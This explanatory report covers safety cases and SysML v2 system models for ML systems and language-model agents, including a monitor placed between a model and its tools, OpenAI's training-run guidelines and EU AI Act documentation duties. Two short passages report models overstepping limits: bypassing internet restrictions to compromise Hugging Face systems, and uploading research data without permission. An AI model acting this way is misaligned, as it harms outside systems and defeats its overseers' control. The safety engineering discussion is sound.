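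The diagrams represent the car's perception system only through messages such as `PerceptionFact_Person`, which represents the car detecting a person. They do not show how often the system misses a half-hidden person or which images engineers used to train it. Nolte and Maurer report no automated check of the example. They expect models to help engineers keep documents consistent, but not to make them complete, because nobody can list every relevant situation on an open road in advance. They admit drawing the diagrams by hand can be tedious, especially for people new to modelling.

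In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) wrote a certification argument for a machine-learning version of ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid collisions. They warned that parts of the argument might have to change because an industry working group had not yet published the standard they hoped to satisfy. ACAS Xu is easier to specify than a pedestrian detector. In its best-known machine-learning version, neural networks imitate a large table of recommended manoeuvres, so engineers can compare a network's advice with the table.

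### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish a system card with a major new language model. The card describes the model, the tests of its abilities and safety, and the safeguards around it. A risk report mainly explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. Both are prose documents with tables and charts. No published example seems to use GSN, SysML or another formal notation, or to come with a machine-readable model of the system.

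Developers have also been moving towards safety cases. In 2024 Anthropic published "sketches of the argument structure" and noted that a full safety case could easily take hundreds of pages. AISI, the British government's institute for AI security, was unsure at the time how much structure safety cases should have. It expected the most important details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the format. This is a reasonable argument against starting with notation, because a GSN diagram can be well formed even if the experiments behind it are poor.

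OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

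A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation must cover how the team trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another employee then writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Any of the senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

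The dissent has much the same purpose as the defeaters in Assurance 2.0, and engineers could write the rule about alerts as a state machine like the one for the braking system's fallback. But published accounts of the guidelines mention no notation or machine-readable model.

In one guideline, OpenAI wants a plan for pausing every affected training run if somebody finds a problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate a safety case. Staff would need to know which safety cases rely on the flawed safeguard. A formal model that recorded those links would make the guideline easier to follow, because a query could list the affected runs in seconds.

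The blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about relying on a list of risks. Lists of operating conditions have the same weakness, and formal notation would not remove it.

By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, among other processes, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before a language model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these safety cases, so outsiders cannot tell how structured they are.

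### Abilities that developers find after training

Carmakers decide what a pedestrian detector is for before they train it. Developers of a general-purpose language model train it on a broad task, such as predicting the next piece of text, and then test it to find out what it can do. These tests sometimes miss something important. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

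This is awkward for a conventional safety case, which starts from a specification and a list of known hazards. Habli and colleagues address this with the BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument, a large GSN structure that combines four narrower arguments. For example, suppose the carmaker uses a language model to answer suppliers' questions, and this assistant can search the company's test reports and send email.

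| Argument | What it has to establish | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Safety measures do not unjustifiably sacrifice other values, such as fairness | Reading every email to catch leaks is worth the loss of privacy |
| System safety | The controls around the AI manage the hazards | An engineer approves any reply about brakes |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one task meets its safety requirements | A trained filter recognises confidential drawings |
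| General-purpose model | Tests and safeguards deal with dangerous abilities | The language model resists requests to reveal secrets |

The argument's main contribution is to separate a model's abilities from the harm they might cause. Habli and colleagues point out that descriptions of AI capabilities often mix the two. One definition they cite, from Google DeepMind, concerns a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. This harm also requires the non-expert to have bad intentions and access to the necessary resources. Similarly, the assistant can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret and a way to send it. The carmaker can therefore reduce the risk by removing the email tool, even if it cannot change the language model.

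The general-purpose part is the least mature. Habli and colleagues base the other three parts on detailed methods they had already developed, including AMLAS, but for the general-purpose part they point to preliminary templates and examples by others. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also find significant limitations in existing safety cases about the alignment of frontier models. Habli co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

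*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers more detailed building blocks based on Claims-Arguments-Evidence. It classifies claims, arguments and evidence, provides templates for combining them, and adds patterns for four situations common with AI.

In one pattern, when testers find a new ability or a new way for the system to fail, they revise the claims and look for evidence to match. Another pattern covers updates. A supplier may change a language model without notifying the company that rents it, so Lee and colleagues propose connecting claims to current measurements and reviewing them whenever the system changes. A third pattern helps a company decide whether a measured risk stays below a threshold.

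The remaining pattern is for tasks without an agreed right answer. Engineers compare the AI with whatever it replaces and argue that it adds little or no risk. For example, if employees accidentally send a confidential file in 1 of every 10,000 emails, an assistant with the same rate would pass. But if the assistant sends ten times as many emails, it would leak ten times as many files. Lee and colleagues also note that many of the existing systems used in such comparisons never received formal certification, so an AI that matches them may not be safe.

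Lee and colleagues' categories include a claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability. A tool could find every claim with this label, but the label does not specify how hard testers must try to elicit the ability before concluding that it is absent. A different prompt or further training may later bring it out. Lee and colleagues applied their method to a government system that evaluates tenders. This example illustrates how to use the method but does not show that it finds more problems than other methods. They also envisage separate programs for building, validating and storing safety cases.

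### A language-model agent in SysML v2

The supplier assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools as well as produce text. An engineer could describe its structure in SysML v2 like this:

```
package SupplierAssistant {
    private import ScalarValues::*;

    port def CallPort;

    part def LanguageModel {
        attribute version : String;
        port calls : CallPort;
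    }
    part def Monitor {
        port incoming : CallPort;
        port approved : CallPort;
    }
    part def Tool {
        attribute readOnly : Boolean;
        port calls : CallPort;
    }

    part def Assistant {
        part languageModel[1] : LanguageModel {
            attribute :>> version = "release-7";
        }
        part monitor[1] : Monitor;
        part reportSearch[1] : Tool {
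            attribute :>> readOnly = true;
        }
        part email[1] : Tool {
            attribute :>> readOnly = false;
        }

        connect languageModel.calls to monitor.incoming;
        connect monitor.approved to reportSearch.calls;
        connect monitor.approved to email.calls;
    }
}
```

The symbol `:>>` gives a value to an attribute that the definition already introduced. A short program can follow the connections and check that every recorded route from the language model to a tool passes through the monitor. If somebody later adds a calendar and connects it directly to the language model, the program can report the mistake.

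The listing also shows that the assistant can read test reports and send email, so it could send a confidential report to the wrong supplier, a risk that neither tool creates alone. The listing doesn't include this flow of information, but engineers should assume it is possible, because a language model can repeat what it has read. If engineers removed the email tool and every other way out, the assistant could not send the report, regardless of its weights.

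Other facts about the assistant do not fit so easily:

| Fact | What an engineer can record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A part for each tool | Whether the list is complete |
| Permissions | `readOnly = true` | Whether the report server enforces it |
| Network connections | Connections between ports | Whether other routes exist |
| Monitor | Its position between the language model and the tools | Which harmful actions it recognises |
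| Model version | "release-7" | Whether the supplier has changed the model without changing the name |
| Goals | A requirement to answer suppliers accurately | What the trained model actually pursues |
| Abilities | Scores on particular tests | What it can do that nobody has tested |
| Responses to unusual prompts | Prompts that testers tried, with the answers | How it responds to all the others |

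Tools, permissions, connections, the monitor and the version fit naturally in the model because engineers choose them and can check each entry against the installed system, correcting any mistakes. But the assistant's goals, abilities and responses come from training. An engineer can record what the company wants or what testers have observed, but this does not establish what the assistant will do next.

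*Utilizing SysML Knowledge in LLMs for Pattern-Based System Architecture Generation* (Arifin, Daengdej and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of a group of agents that draft SysML models from written specifications. A supervising agent coordinates five specialists, including one for requirements and one for functions, and arrows show the order in which they work. The model's parameters include the name of the language model (`gpt-5`), its access key, the input file and the full prompt.

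The prompt asks for at least ten items of each type in a fixed format. A program could check the count and format, but neither the prompt nor the diagram determines whether the requirements are the right ones, so Arifin and colleagues have people review the output before accepting it.

The system model of the supplier assistant contains no connection to the public internet, but this does not prove that the company's network has none, under either an open-world or a closed-world reading. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed internet restrictions during internal tests and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. A diagram of the intended connections would have omitted some that mattered. Testing the isolation provides evidence that a system model cannot, and OpenAI says it now does this continually and trains frontier models without live internet access.

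An agent can also misuse a connection that its designers intended. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. For the supplier assistant, an email with an invented test result would pass through the same ports as a correct one. The monitor would have to judge the content, but SysML v2 has no precise definition of "invented", just as it has none of "pedestrian".

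### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, how software components feed into one another, the training data, the arrangements for human oversight, and signed and dated test reports. A system model could supply the version and the connections between components, but the reasons for design choices would probably remain in prose.

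The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. The later one is for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside these duties because they have their own approval rules, though EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those rules. The braking system's developers would therefore look first to vehicle law and standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

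Developers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties under the Act, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Annex XI requires documentation of the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training methods and data, and the computing power and energy used. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, it also requires evaluation results and details of adversarial testing.

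Neither annex prescribes a notation. A developer could use a SysML diagram or a clear paragraph to explain how components feed into one another. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a standard format because it includes a form with fixed headings. The form helps officials find the same information about different models, but its entries are ordinary text and numbers, with no rules that a program could use to detect contradictions.

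Companies also have to satisfy several laws at once. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices meet both the EU's requirements and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks. It uses "systemic" both for the risks California calls catastrophic and for those the EU calls systemic. This keeps the text short, but it is a case of construct overload, and readers cannot tell from the word alone which law a particular safeguard is meant to satisfy.
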